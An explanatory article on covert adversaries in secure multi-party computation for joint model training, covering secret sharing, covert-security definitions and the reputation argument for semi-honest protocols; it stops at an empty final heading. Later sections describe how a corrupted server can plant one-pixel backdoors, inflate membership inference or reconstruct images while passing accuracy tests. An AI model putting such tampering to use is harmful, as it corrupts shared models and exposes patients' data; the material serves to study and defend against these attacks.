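# Covert adversaries in collaborative learning: the threat model, verification, and corrupted data owners

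## Training together on data that nobody shares

In collaborative learning, several organisations train a machine-learning model together without sharing their data. They can do this with secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. The participants need protection from one another, because any of them may want to learn the others' data or manipulate the result. A covert adversary is a participant, or a group of participants, that is willing to break the protocol but does not want to be caught.

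A hospital in Munich and another in Rome each had records of 24 cancer patients who had received targeted, high-dose radiation for metastases in the adrenal gland, too few to support many conclusions. According to heise online's *39C3*, the hospitals used MPC to analyse all 48 records jointly, without moving the records or letting either side view the other's raw data. That study was a statistical analysis, but the reasons for it apply even more strongly to training a model. *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption* lists some of them: a single site sees too few cases of a rare disease, and a model trained on one hospital's patients may generalise badly to another's. Privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, severely limit putting all the records in one place. Banks face a similar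 problem with transaction records.

*A Scalable Approach for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning* (So, Guler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes a setting with N data owners, each with a table of examples and their labels. They want the model they would get by training on all the tables combined, but they have no trusted party to combine them. Each owner should learn the final model and nothing more about the other tables, so the intermediate models must also stay hidden.

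A data domain here is one participant in joint training together with the dataset it holds. The term comes from transfer learning, in which knowledge from a source domain with plenty of labelled data improves a model for a target domain with little. *VerifyTL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to participants who are all short of data, so each is both a source and a target.

Federated learning is the best-known form of collaborative learning. *Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wang, Pal and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which every worker trains the same model on its own data, and a central node averages the results and sends them back for another round. The raw data stay with each worker, but the updates sent to the central node can leak information about them. MPC hides the updates as well as the raw data.

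### Arithmetic on shares

The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking shares that reveal it only when combined. In the additive version, the shares add up to the secret. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, do arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. Hospital A has had 12 relapses among its patients and wants to keep the number private. It draws two random numbers, 80 and 89, and sends 80 to B and 89 to C. It keeps 12 − 80 − 89, which is 45 modulo 101. If B and C pool their shares, they learn nothing about the secret, because A's share could be any of the 101 possible numbers, and each would give a different secret.

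Hospital B shares its count, 7, in the same way. To add the two counts, each hospital adds the two shares it holds. The hospitals don't need to exchange messages for this step, because the six shares add up to the same total in any order.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two sums contains terms such as A's share of one number times B's share of the other, and no single hospital holds both factors. The standard solution is a multiplication triple, also known as a Beaver triple, which the hospitals prepare in advance. It consists of shares of two random numbers a and b that nobody knows, and shares of their product c = ab. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) presents a version in which the hospitals multiply x and y as follows.

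1. Each hospital subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The hospitals announce these differences and add them up, so that everyone learns d = x − a and e = y − b.
3. Each hospital computes d times its share of b, plus e times its share of a, plus its share of c. One hospital, say A, also adds de.

The results are shares of xy, since xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de. With x = 12, y = 7 and the triple a = 5, b = 4, c = 20, the numbers come out like this:

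| Value | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| y | 30 | 50 | 28 | 7 |
| x + y | 75 | 29 | 16 | 19 |
| a | 60 | 33 | 13 | 5 |
| b | 21 | 70 | 14 | 4 |
| c = ab | 50 | 9 | 62 | 20 |
| d = x − a | 86 | 47 | 76 | 7 |
| e = y − b | 9 | 81 | 14 | 3 |
| xy | 95 | 93 | 98 | 84 |

Hospital A's last entry, for instance, is 7 × 21 + 3 × 60 + 50 + 7 × 3 = 398, which is 95 modulo 101. Everyone has seen that d = 7 and e = 3, but this reveals nothing about the secrets, because a was random and unknown, so x − a is just as random. The hospitals can use each triple only once. If they used the same a to mask another secret, anyone could subtract the two announced differences and learn how far apart the secrets are.

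Making the triples is the slow part. Each hospital draws its own random shares of a and b, so that no one knows the totals. Computing the product c again involves mixed terms, which multiply one hospital's share by another's, and the hospitals compute those with slow public-key cryptography. Because the triples do not depend on anybody's data, the hospitals can make them beforehand, in an offline phase. This leaves only quick arithmetic for the online phase, when the real inputs arrive.

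Most of training consists of addition and multiplication. To train a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, the parties multiply each example's features by the model's weights and add up the results. They pass the total through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability, and subtract the true label. They then multiply the difference by the features to get the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights. Because the sigmoid is neither a sum nor a product, So and colleagues replace it with a polynomial approximation. They also convert real-valued data into integers modulo a large prime, 2²⁶ − 5 in one experiment. They trained such models among as many as 50 parties using a different kind of secret sharing, invented by Adi Shamir.

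### The ideal-world test

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an ideal world, because a list of requirements, such as private inputs and correct output, may leave something out. Aumann and Lindell (2009) summarise this definition in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* before they modify it. In the ideal world, every participant sends an input to a trusted party that no one can corrupt, which computes the function and returns the outputs. A real protocol is secure if corrupted parties can achieve nothing by attacking it that they could not achieve in the ideal world. More exactly, for every adversary attacking the real protocol there must be an adversary in the ideal world, called a simulator, such that no efficient computation can tell the two outcomes apart. The outcome is what the adversary ends up with together with what the honest parties receive.

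An example from Escudero shows why privacy and correctness belong in one definition. Three parties compute (x₁ · x₂) · x₃, and the corrupted first party enters 0. In the ideal world, it gets back 0 and learns nothing about x₃. Suppose that in the real protocol it can add an undetected error δ to the first product. The output becomes δ · x₃, and the first party can divide by δ to recover x₃, so an arithmetic error has exposed another party's data. If x₃ is 7 and δ is 2, the first party receives 14 and divides by 2 to get 7.

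The test does not rule out two problems that matter a great deal for joint training. First, a party may choose its own input. The trusted party would accept whatever hospital A sent it, so the protocol still passes the test if A reports 40 relapses instead of 12. Second, the output itself may reveal something. In the example above, the hospitals learn that x + y = 19. Hospital A knows that its own count is 12, so it can work out that B's is 7, even if the secret sharing has no flaw. When the output is a trained model, the inference is less direct, but an outsider can sometimes tell from the model's error on a record whether that record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it can be a step towards reconstructing whole training examples. A stronger protocol for the same function would solve neither problem, because both would remain even with a trusted party.

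### What corrupted parties may do, and how many there are

Cryptographers call a party corrupted when an adversary controls it. A semi-honest, or passive, adversary has its parties follow the protocol exactly, but keeps every message they receive and tries to learn more from those messages than it should. Aumann and Lindell consider this a fair model of accidental leakage among parties who essentially trust one another, but too weak for many other settings. A malicious, or active, adversary may have its parties deviate in any way, for example by sending false messages, staying silent, or coordinating their lies.

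The protocol in the table is secure against semi-honest hospitals, even if two of them pool everything they have seen. (The usual definition of semi-honest, used here, allows such collusion, although the one in *VerifyTL* does not.) It has no defence against a malicious hospital. When the hospitals reveal x + y, C should announce 16. If it announces 26, the total comes out as 29 instead of 19. A and B cannot notice, since any number from 0 to 100 is a plausible share. C can shift the total by any amount it chooses without knowing the true total. Protocols for malicious adversaries therefore add a way to check the shares, commonly a message authentication code (MAC), which is a tag computed with a secret key that shows whether someone has altered a value. If the check fails, the honest parties abort, meaning they stop without an output.

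The number of parties the adversary controls matters as much as what they do. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MPC protocols, makes the usual distinction between an honest and a dishonest majority. With an honest majority, fewer than half of the n parties are corrupted, and protocols tend to be simpler and faster. With a dishonest majority, half or more may be corrupted, usually up to n − 1, so that a participant needs to trust only itself. Two organisations working alone are always in this second setting, because one corrupted party is half of them. With more participants, the choice of setting depends on a judgement about who might collude. Bio-IT World's *‘Secret Shares’ of Patient Health Data Enable Secure Multiparty Research* (2024) quotes a researcher named Ballhausen on a project with German and Italian patient data. The project's configuration needs at least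 three independent computing nodes, so that even two colluding nodes cannot get at the third party's information.

Protecting against n − 1 corrupted parties slows the computation. It also means that no protocol can guarantee that the honest parties receive an output, as De Viti and colleagues note. A corrupted party can always refuse to send its share. It may even wait until it has learned the result and then leave the others with nothing, or force one abort after another until they give up. A protocol can still guarantee that any output the honest parties do receive is correct for the inputs provided.

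### Where a corrupted data domain can act

The phrase "the inputs that went in" leaves out a lot when the inputs are training data. A corrupted data domain can interfere with its data, its local training, or the joint computation.

A corrupted data owner can change its data before any protocol begins. A hospital might relabel some malignant scans as benign so that the joint model misses similar tumours. This is an example of poisoning, which means corrupting training data or updates so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants.

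A corrupted data owner can also keep its records intact and falsify what it computes from them. In *VerifyTL*, each domain first trains a neural network alone and extracts representations, the network's numerical descriptions of the training examples. It then splits these representations into shares for the others. A domain with good scans can therefore still supply false representations. In federated learning the equivalent is a false update, so Wang and colleagues list model poisoning separately from data poisoning.

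A corrupted party can also behave honestly until the joint computation starts and then tamper with that. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, study additive attacks, in which a corrupted party turns a product x · y into x · y + ε. Nearly all protocols designed for semi-honest parties are open to such errors. The attacker must choose ε without seeing x or y, but it can still plan its attack if it knows where in the training a multiplication occurs. Much of the paper concerns outsourced training, in which clients supply secret-shared data and separate servers do the computing. A corrupted server there has no training data of its own to falsify, so it can only tamper with the joint computation.

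In the ideal world, false data and false representations are both inputs, and the trusted party would accept them. The ideal world rules out only tampering with the joint computation, so that is all a cryptographic check can catch. The boundary between an input and tampering depends on the design. In the scheme of So and colleagues, the parties share their datasets at the start, and every later gradient is a step of the protocol. A false gradient is therefore a deviation from the protocol, although the scheme is built for semi-honest parties and does not guarantee that the deviation will be detected. Under *VerifyTL*, the same kind of dishonesty during pre-training would count as an input.

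### What "covert" means here

The word "covert" describes the cheating, not the computation. Aumann and Lindell chose it for adversaries who will deviate from a protocol if they expect to get away with it, and their definition requires a guaranteed chance of catching them. Every MPC protocol hides the inputs, whatever adversary it guards against, and the parties all know that they are taking part. A separate line of cryptography, which is called covert computation only by coincidence, hides from the participants whether anyone else is taking part.

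"Covert" adversaries are easy to confuse with the "stealthy" attacks that machine-learning researchers describe. A stealthy attack is hard to notice in the finished model because overall accuracy barely changes and only a few chosen examples go wrong. The hospital that relabels a handful of scans may be very stealthy, but it has not cheated in the cryptographers' sense. For Aumann and Lindell, cheating means achieving something that would be impossible with a trusted party, and this hospital could have sent a trusted party the same scans. Jagielski and colleagues use "covert" in their title for attacks that are stealthy and also break the protocol. However, the protocols they attack assume semi-honest parties and do not guarantee any chance of detecting cheating, so the cryptography itself would not deter a covert adversary.

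## What makes an adversary covert

Aumann and Lindell designed the covert model for participants like a hospital that would look at another hospital's patient records if nobody could find out. Such a hospital is not semi-honest, because it is willing to break the protocol, but it also would not attack regardless of the consequences. Aumann and Lindell argue that in business, finance, politics and diplomacy, nobody can assume honest behaviour, but the companies and institutions involved cannot risk the embarrassment and bad press of being exposed as cheats. They see the same motives in smaller settings, such as the election of a country club's president or an online game that expels players who cheat. They offer no data for this judgement about how people behave.

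Aumann and Lindell's other argument for the covert model is efficiency. When the first version of their paper appeared in 2007, very few efficient protocols could withstand malicious adversaries. They wanted a realistic model that still allowed fast protocols, and with ε at 1/2 their two-party protocol is slower than its semi-honest counterpart by only a constant factor. De Viti and colleagues still cite high overhead, especially in the malicious setting, as a reason why few real applications use MPC.

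A participant that fears exposure may still cheat if the possible gain outweighs the risk. Aumann and Lindell therefore give each protocol a deterrence factor ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, which sets how likely cheating is to be caught. The honest parties can choose a protocol with a higher ε when more is at stake. Two natural ways to define this idea formally fail.

### Two definitions that fail

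A party that fears exposure will presumably deviate only in ways that nobody can notice. So one could call an adversary covert if no efficient test can tell its messages from an honest party's, and require protocols to be secure only against such adversaries. Canetti and Ostrovsky, in *Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties*, had already studied parties whose deviations are indistinguishable from honest behaviour, although they worried that even supposedly honest parties might deviate this way.

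Aumann and Lindell find several faults with the definition. Suppose a protocol tells hospital C to toss a fair coin and announce the result, and C uses a coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. A test over many tosses would expose the bias, so C does not count as covert, and the definition offers no protection against it. The definition assumes that C would be too afraid of exposure to behave like this. But a single run would not expose C, because the others see only one bit and an honest hospital also announces 1 half the time.

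Even if a test exists that would reveal the adversary, the honest parties may not have it. They would need to analyse all the traffic of a run to apply it, and if the designers wrote the test into the protocol, the adversary could read it and shape its messages to pass. An adversary that tolerates exposure in one run out of a million isn't covert in this sense, so the definition guarantees nothing against it, and it might learn everyone's data in every run.

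The alternative is to build detection into the protocol and set a minimum rate for it. The protocol specifies when the honest parties should output a message that a certain party has cheated, and it counts as secure if they catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. This definition deals with all the earlier objections, but no protocol can satisfy it. An adversary could cheat in a random 1% of runs and behave honestly in the rest. The honest parties could then catch it in at most 1% of runs, but if ε is 1/2, the definition requires them to catch it in 50%.

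### Tying detection to cheating

Aumann and Lindell solve this by making the chance of detection proportional to the chance of cheating. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε · p. If ε is 1/2, the adversary that cheats in 1% of runs must be caught in at least 0.5% of them. That rate is low because the adversary rarely cheats. Over a thousand runs it makes about ten attempts, and the chance that all ten go unnoticed is at most 1 in 1,024.

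"Cheating" keeps its narrow meaning of achieving something impossible with a trusted party. A hospital that uses a pseudorandom generator where the protocol calls for true randomness has deviated, but it has gained nothing, so nobody needs to catch it. In the 2007 version, Aumann and Lindell therefore say that an attack either fails, because the adversary could have worked out everything it saw from what a trusted party would have given it, or succeeds, in which case the honest parties have a good chance of catching it.

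A spot check is one way to obtain such a chance. Aumann and Lindell's protocol adapts an older one by Andrew Yao, in which one party encodes the function as an encrypted circuit and the other evaluates it. A dishonest builder could encode a different function, for instance one that outputs the evaluator's private data. So the evaluator asks for several circuits, picks one at random to use, and has the builder open all the others. If there are two circuits and one is faulty, the evaluator finds the fault half the time. With ten circuits, a builder that slips in a faulty one escapes only if the evaluator keeps that one, so ε is about 9/10. Opening the circuits reveals no data because the builder has not yet sent the keys for its own input.

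A naive spot check may catch cheating less often than its apparent rate, though. The builder could, at least in theory, make a circuit with two sets of keys, one that decrypts it to the agreed function and one that decrypts it to something else. It would hand over the good keys for the inspected circuits and the bad ones for the circuit in use. Aumann and Lindell prevent this by making the builder commit to the keys for its own input by sending them in a sealed form that it cannot change afterwards.

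The definition requires detection accuracy, which means that the probability of honest parties accusing another honest party must be negligible. In cryptography, a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other power of n as n increases, where n is the security parameter that determines key lengths, among other things. Without this requirement, a cheater could blame the accusation on a glitch in the protocol. All the honest parties must also name the same cheater, since they can hardly punish anyone while they disagree about who cheated. An abort with such agreement is called an identifiable abort. The accusation convinces the other participants, but outsiders would need a certificate that they could check themselves.

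A party that stops partway through the protocol may count as a cheater, even if its computer has simply failed. Aumann and Lindell answer that each party can save its input, random numbers and received messages to disk before it sends anything, and then resume after a reboot. They would regard a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment as highly suspicious. This seems fair for a short computation, but honest machines have many more opportunities to fail during a long training run. A stricter version of the definition forbids the honest parties from accusing a party that merely stops, and the journal version of their paper describes how to modify the main protocol to meet it.

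### What a caught cheater keeps

The ε · p rule doesn't specify what the cheater gains before the others catch it. Aumann and Lindell give three formulations, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest is the failed-simulation formulation. It keeps the ordinary trusted party, which accepts inputs, returns outputs and has no instruction for cheating. Under the standard definition of security, no efficient test may tell the ideal world from the real one. Here a test may succeed, provided that the honest parties catch a cheater often enough:

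Pr[the honest parties name a cheater] ≥ ε · |Pr[the test outputs 1 in the ideal world] − Pr[the test outputs 1 in the real world]| − μ

The last term, μ, is negligible. If a test outputs 1 in 30% of ideal runs and in 50% of real runs, the difference is 20 percentage points. With ε equal to 1/2, the honest parties must therefore name a cheater in at least 10% of real runs. The formula does not limit what the cheater may have learned by the time it is named.

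The failed-simulation formulation also lets an adversary's risk of being caught depend on other people's data. Aumann and Lindell show this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two messages and a receiver obtains one of them without revealing which. The sender encrypts both messages, and the receiver gets the key to the one it wants through a secure sub-protocol. A corrupted sender supplies a working key for the first message and a broken key for the second. A receiver that wants the second message finds that the key does not work and accuses the sender, but a receiver that wants the first notices nothing. The protocol satisfies the formulation with ε = 1, even though the sender's risk depends entirely on the receiver's secret choice. In joint training, a hospital might find an attack that puts it at risk only when the other hospitals' records are worth stealing.

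The explicit-cheat formulation rules this out by adding an instruction to the ideal world. A corrupted party may send the trusted party the word "cheat" in place of an input. The trusted party then gives the adversary all the honest parties' inputs. With probability ε, it also announces to everyone which party cheated, but the adversary keeps the inputs. With probability 1 − ε, it makes no announcement, and the adversary chooses the honest parties' outputs, which in joint training would mean choosing their model. Because "cheat" replaces an input, the adversary must decide whether to cheat before it can see whether the data justify the risk.

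In this ideal world, the adversary can still abort after receiving its own output, but the trusted party then tells the honest parties who was responsible.

In the strong explicit-cheat formulation, the trusted party tosses the coin first and hands over the honest parties' inputs only if the cheating goes unnoticed, so a cheater that is caught learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker rule to a law that lets bank robbers keep the money after their arrest, which would deter fewer robberies.

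Suppose ε is 0.8 and a party cheats in 100 separate runs, and its partners continue even after catching it. Under the explicit-cheat formulation, it could see their data all 100 times, and they would catch it about 80 times. Under the strong formulation, it would see their data only about 20 times. Aumann and Lindell prove that the two formulations differ by taking a protocol that is secure in the strong sense and adding a rule that any party that detects a cheater sends its own input to the cheater. The modified protocol still satisfies the explicit-cheat formulation but not the strong one.

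Nargis and Hasan write in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* that most of the later literature uses "covert" to mean the strong formulation, and that protocol designers do not use the other two. This preference is easy to understand for medical records, because punishing a cheater does not undo what the cheater has learned.

Training consists of a long series of smaller computations, so it matters whether the guarantee still holds when the parties run one protocol after another. Aumann and Lindell prove that it does, as long as the protocols do not overlap in time. Under the failed-simulation formulation, the series has the lowest deterrence factor among its protocols. If every step but one has an ε of 0.9 and the last has 0.5, the guarantee for the series is 0.5, since an adversary can cheat only in that last step. Their result for both explicit-cheat formulations is more useful to designers,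 who can replace each sub-protocol with a trusted party that accepts the "cheat" instruction when proving a larger protocol secure. The 2007 version claimed this result for all three formulations, but the journal version retracts the claim for failed simulation and leaves the question open.

### The three models compared

The definition of covert security covers every efficient adversary, including a fully malicious one that doesn't care about being caught. It also covers any number of corrupted parties, whereas an earlier notion of detectable cheating assumed an honest majority. A covert-secure protocol still provides its stated chance of detection against a reckless adversary, but that may be little comfort, because the adversary will cheat anyway and, under the strong formulation, succeed with probability up to 1 − ε. Under the weaker formulations, it may get the data every time. The definition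 doesn't assume that adversaries want to avoid exposure, but that wish is the reason to expect that participants won't try to cheat.

In *Efficient Secure Two-Party Protocols*, Hazay and Lindell (2010) generally prefer malicious security because no attack can then succeed. They present the covert model as a compromise for cases where malicious security is too inefficient. They add that semi-honest security, besides suiting groups that trust one another, may be enough where someone can ensure that every participant runs the correct software.

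| | Semi-honest | Covert (strong formulation) | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| What corrupted parties may do | Follow the protocol and study what they see | Anything | Anything |
| What the protocol guarantees | Those who follow it learn nothing beyond their outputs | The honest parties catch cheating with probability at least ε | Cheating fails |
| Chance that active cheating succeeds | No guaranteed limit | Up to 1 − ε | Negligible |
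| What the honest parties learn about a cheater | Nothing | Its identity, when they catch it | In some protocols its identity, in others only that a check failed |
| Where the model fits | Participants essentially trust one another | Participants have a reputation to lose | Participants may not care about exposure |

The original covert definition covers only adversaries that control a fixed set of parties from the start. Hazay and Lindell contrast this with adaptive corruption, in which the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt during the run, as when a hacker breaks into a hospital's server halfway through training. Nargis and Hasan extend the covert definition to adaptive corruption.

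### How the guarantees relate

A protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries is also secure against covert ones, in all three formulations and for any ε from 0 to 1. Aumann and Lindell prove this by showing that a simulator can always reproduce an attack on such a protocol in the ordinary ideal world, so it never uses the "cheat" instruction. The protocol qualifies even with ε = 1, although the honest parties may never catch anyone, because no attempt to cheat succeeds.

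In the journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell define malicious security so that the honest parties learn who caused an abort. They write that most multiparty protocols achieve this, but not all. A protocol that aborts without identifying who caused it may still make cheating fail, but their theorem as stated does not cover it.

In the other direction, covert security implies semi-honest security, as long as ε is not negligible. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol, so by detection accuracy the others practically never accuse them, and the left-hand side of the inequality above is close to zero. If ε is 1/2, the gap between the ideal and real worlds is at most about twice the left-hand side, so it is also close to zero. If ε were 0, the inequality would hold for any gap, so the definition would require nothing.

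"Semi-honest" has a slightly unusual meaning in this theorem. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) explains that, surprisingly, a protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries is not always secure against semi-honest ones. An exercise from the University of Illinois gives a small counterexample. Hospitals A and B each hold a bit, and B should learn the product of the two. In the protocol, A sends its bit to B, which multiplies the two bits.

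If B's bit is 0, the product is 0 whatever A's bit is, so B should learn nothing about A's bit. B sees A's bit anyway, so the protocol fails the semi-honest definition. It still meets the malicious definition, because a malicious B could also learn A's bit in the ideal world by telling the trusted party that its own bit is 1, which makes the product equal to A's bit.

Hazay and Lindell remove the anomaly by letting a semi-honest adversary change its input too. This makes the adversary more powerful but easier to defend against, because the simulator in the ideal world gains the same freedom. The journal version of Aumann and Lindell's paper proves its theorem for these "augmented" semi-honest adversaries, a qualification missing from the 2007 version.

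When ε = 1, the honest parties catch every cheat. Aumann and Lindell prove that covert security then amounts to malicious security under the strong explicit-cheat formulation. A caught cheater learns nothing under that formulation, so sending "cheat" achieves no more than aborting would, and the proof relabels the honest parties' accusations as aborts. The failed-simulation and explicit-cheat formulations remain weaker than malicious security even at ε = 1, because a cheater who is certain to be caught can still finish the run with everyone's data.

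The equivalence for the strong formulation requires ε to be within a negligible distance of 1, and 0.99 is not. At 0.99, an attacker still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking all the data and choosing the model that everyone else receives. A spot check that keeps one circuit and opens the rest can't realistically bring ε close enough to 1, because it needs 100 circuits to reduce the attacker's chance to one in a hundred and a million to reduce it to one in a million.

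## Whether reputation alone protects an unverified training run

Many designers of private training systems choose a semi-honest protocol, which does not guarantee any chance of catching a cheat, and rely on the participants being established organisations with reputations to lose. De Viti and colleagues write that in semi-honest protocols integrity is "guaranteed by assumption". There are sensible reasons for this assumption, and at least one large company has relied on it commercially.

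### The case for relying on reputation

*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a semi-honest protocol that Google had already used for several years to measure whether online advertising leads to sales. The advertising company knows who saw an ad, and the retailer knows who bought the product and what they paid. They learn how many people did both and how much those people spent in total, but not who they were. On a typical day, each pair of companies ran the protocol about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each side.

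Ion and colleagues treated the protocol's security as one part of a wider risk analysis. They also considered what each company would gain by cheating, how sensitive the data were, how much the companies trusted each other, and whether contracts or code audits could enforce good behaviour. Protection against malicious parties would have added a lot of network traffic, which was their main expense, and they settled on semi-honest security.

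They also point out that a semi-honest protocol protects both companies against data breaches, because its logs reveal nothing beyond the agreed output. This protection doesn't depend on reputation, but it holds only if the intruder does no more than read files. An intruder who changes the software on a company's server turns that company into a malicious participant, and the company's concern for its reputation will not restrain the intruder.

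The savings can be large in machine learning too. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two levels of security on the task of privately checking how well a small image classifier withstands slight changes to its inputs. With a general-purpose MPC toolkit, moving from a semi-honest to a malicious-secure protocol raised the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. A specialised semi-honest version took 4.3 seconds and sent 113 megabytes. Its designers expect a specialised malicious-secure version would also be much faster than the general-purpose one, but they have not built it.

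The gap is sometimes narrower. When De Viti and colleagues compared numbers privately over a slow network, a malicious-secure three-party protocol beat Yao's semi-honest encrypted circuits, which send a lot of data.

Training repeats the computationally heavy steps many times, so even a modest slowdown matters. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organisations that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a credit-card company looking for fraud. Each organisation runs its own neural network on its own records, and three servers use MPC to train one further layer on the combined results. In a test on small colour images, a batch of 128 examples took 14.57 seconds with semi-honest security on a single thread of a laptop. At that speed, training this one layer for 20 passes through the images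 would take more than a day, not counting the offline phase. If malicious security tripled the time, the same run would take more than three days.

Jin and colleagues chose the semi-honest model because different organisations would operate the three servers. They judge that the reputational and legal consequences of cheating outweigh what an operator might gain.

Cheating harms a party's reputation only if someone discovers it. The obvious way to detect a tampered training run is to test the finished model. *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, a 2020 workshop paper by Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues, sketches how this could work. The servers train with a semi-honest protocol and keep the model in shares. Before anyone uses the model, they run it on examples with known answers and accept it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed threshold. The test needs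 protection against malicious parties, since a cheat could otherwise fake the result, but running a model takes far less computation than training it. An attacker learns one bit from whether the model passes, which should be fairly harmless when the training set is large.

If such a test were enough, malicious security throughout training might be "overkill", as Escudero and colleagues put it. They cite earlier work in which malicious security roughly quadrupled the resources needed just to run a model, and they expected a bigger increase for training.

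Research on private learning commonly uses the semi-honest model, often because it has lower overhead. *LRD-MPC* (2026), a method for running models on private data, uses semi-honest protocols for this reason. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) leaves malicious security to future work, and the scheme of So and colleagues for training among 50 parties is also semi-honest. Jagielski and colleagues list more training frameworks with the same limitation. The protocols in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026) can provide either semi-honest or malicious security, and users switch between them by replacing the underlying MPC scheme.

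### How a tampered model can pass the test

After proposing the accuracy test, Escudero and colleagues showed how it could fail. They gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes it return the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a particular mark.

Their example was a support vector machine, a simple classifier, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "1" if the total is above zero. Suppose an image of a 0 scores −3, and one corner pixel is black in every ordinary image. Black counts as 0, so the corner pixel adds nothing to the score whether its weight is 0.1 or 50. No test on ordinary images can reveal the difference. But if the weight is 50, anyone who turns that pixel white, which counts as 1, raises the score from −3 to 47, and the model classifies the 0 as a 1.

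Escudero and colleagues produced a one-pixel backdoor of this kind without changing the training data, by simulating errors that a corrupted server could introduce during training. They tested it on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest training | 99.1% | 1.9% |
| Digits, tampered training | 99.9% | 99.8% |
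| Photographs, honest training | 50% | 0.1% |
| Photographs, tampered training | 57.6% | 100% |

Both tampered models scored higher on ordinary images than their honest counterparts, so an accuracy threshold that accepted the honest model would also have accepted the tampered one. The photograph result is weak evidence because even the honest model was right only half the time. The digit result is stronger evidence, although telling 0s from 1s is among the easiest image classification tasks.

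### The 2025 attack study

The same four researchers returned to the problem in May 2025 with a much broader set of attacks. Their attacker can only add errors to products of secret values, and it cannot see those values. This limit is realistic for many protocols because, with an honest majority, most semi-honest protocols hide the inputs of additions and multiplications even from a misbehaving server, which can only shift the results of multiplications. In operations such as comparisons, an error may depend on the secret values, but in the 2020 paper the researchers treated these errors, too, as additions to the result.

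Jagielski and colleagues assume that the data owners, who are separate from the computing servers, contribute honest data, so any harm in the experiments comes only from tampering with the computation. They trained models in an ordinary program without secret sharing and inserted the errors that a corrupted server could have caused, rather than attacking a running MPC system. They tested linear models and small neural networks on four datasets.

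| Aim of the attack | Result | Stealthy, by the study's own classification |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor, or force errors on chosen inputs | Succeeded almost always, with an average accuracy loss of at most 2.3% for linear models and 4% for neural networks | Yes |
| Find out which records were in the training data | In one case, the share of training records identified rose from 3.0% to 76.0% | Yes |
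| Make the model worse for one group | Accuracy fell by 7.2 points for one state and 2.7 points elsewhere | No |
| Reconstruct training images | Recovered near-exact images, but accuracy fell to 10% | No |

Jagielski and colleagues write in their abstract that an attacker can run essentially no risk of detection, and they list exact reconstruction of training data among the possible harms. By their own classification, no single attack in the study combines exact reconstruction with so low a risk of detection. Anyone who tried to use a model with 10% accuracy would see that something was wrong. The reputation argument is therefore partly right, because testing reveals gross tampering.

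Backdoors and targeted errors are a more serious problem for the argument from reputation. The parties can't easily spot a loss of 2% or 4% because they have no honestly trained model for comparison. Suppose some hospitals agree to accept any model that is at least 85% accurate. Honest training would have given them 91%, and tampering reduces this to 87%. The model passes, and the hospitals have no reason to suspect a loss. They could set the threshold at 90% only if they already knew roughly what honest training would achieve on data that none of them has seen in full. Training a second time wouldn't settle the matter, since a corrupted server could tamper with both runs.

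The attack on one state's accuracy is harder to classify. If that state supplied a twentieth of the test records, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.9 points, no more than it falls under some of the stealthy attacks. Reporting accuracy separately for each state would reveal the difference, but the parties would have to think of checking that particular group, and a consortium with data from many places could divide its records in many ways.

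### What tampering does to privacy

Tampering with training under a semi-honest protocol can reveal which records were in the training data, as well as degrade the model, even though the attacker never sees the secret values. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with membership inference, measuring the share of training records an attacker can identify from the model at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 records that were not in the training data. For logistic regression on the Texas dataset, the share was 3.0% after honest training and 76.0% after tampering.

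Suppose an attacker has a list of 101,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. If the training was honest, the attacker correctly flags 30 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags about 100 other people, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are right. If it tampered with the training, it correctly flags 760 and still wrongly flags about 100, so almost nine in ten are right. When the training data are the records of patients with a certain disease, each correct flag reveals a person's diagnosis.

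The 3.0% is leakage from the model itself, which would remain even if a trusted party did the training. The rise to 76.0% could not happen in that case, because a trusted party would have trained the model correctly.

The reconstruction attack went further and recovered training images almost exactly, but it ruined the model. How much this damage helps protect the data depends on whether the parties test the model before or after opening it. If they open it first, the attacker may already have the images by the time anyone complains. If they test it while it is still in shares, as Escudero and colleagues proposed, and refuse to open a model that fails, they would presumably stop the attack. This test wouldn't stop membership inference, because the model would pass.

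### When nobody can say who did it

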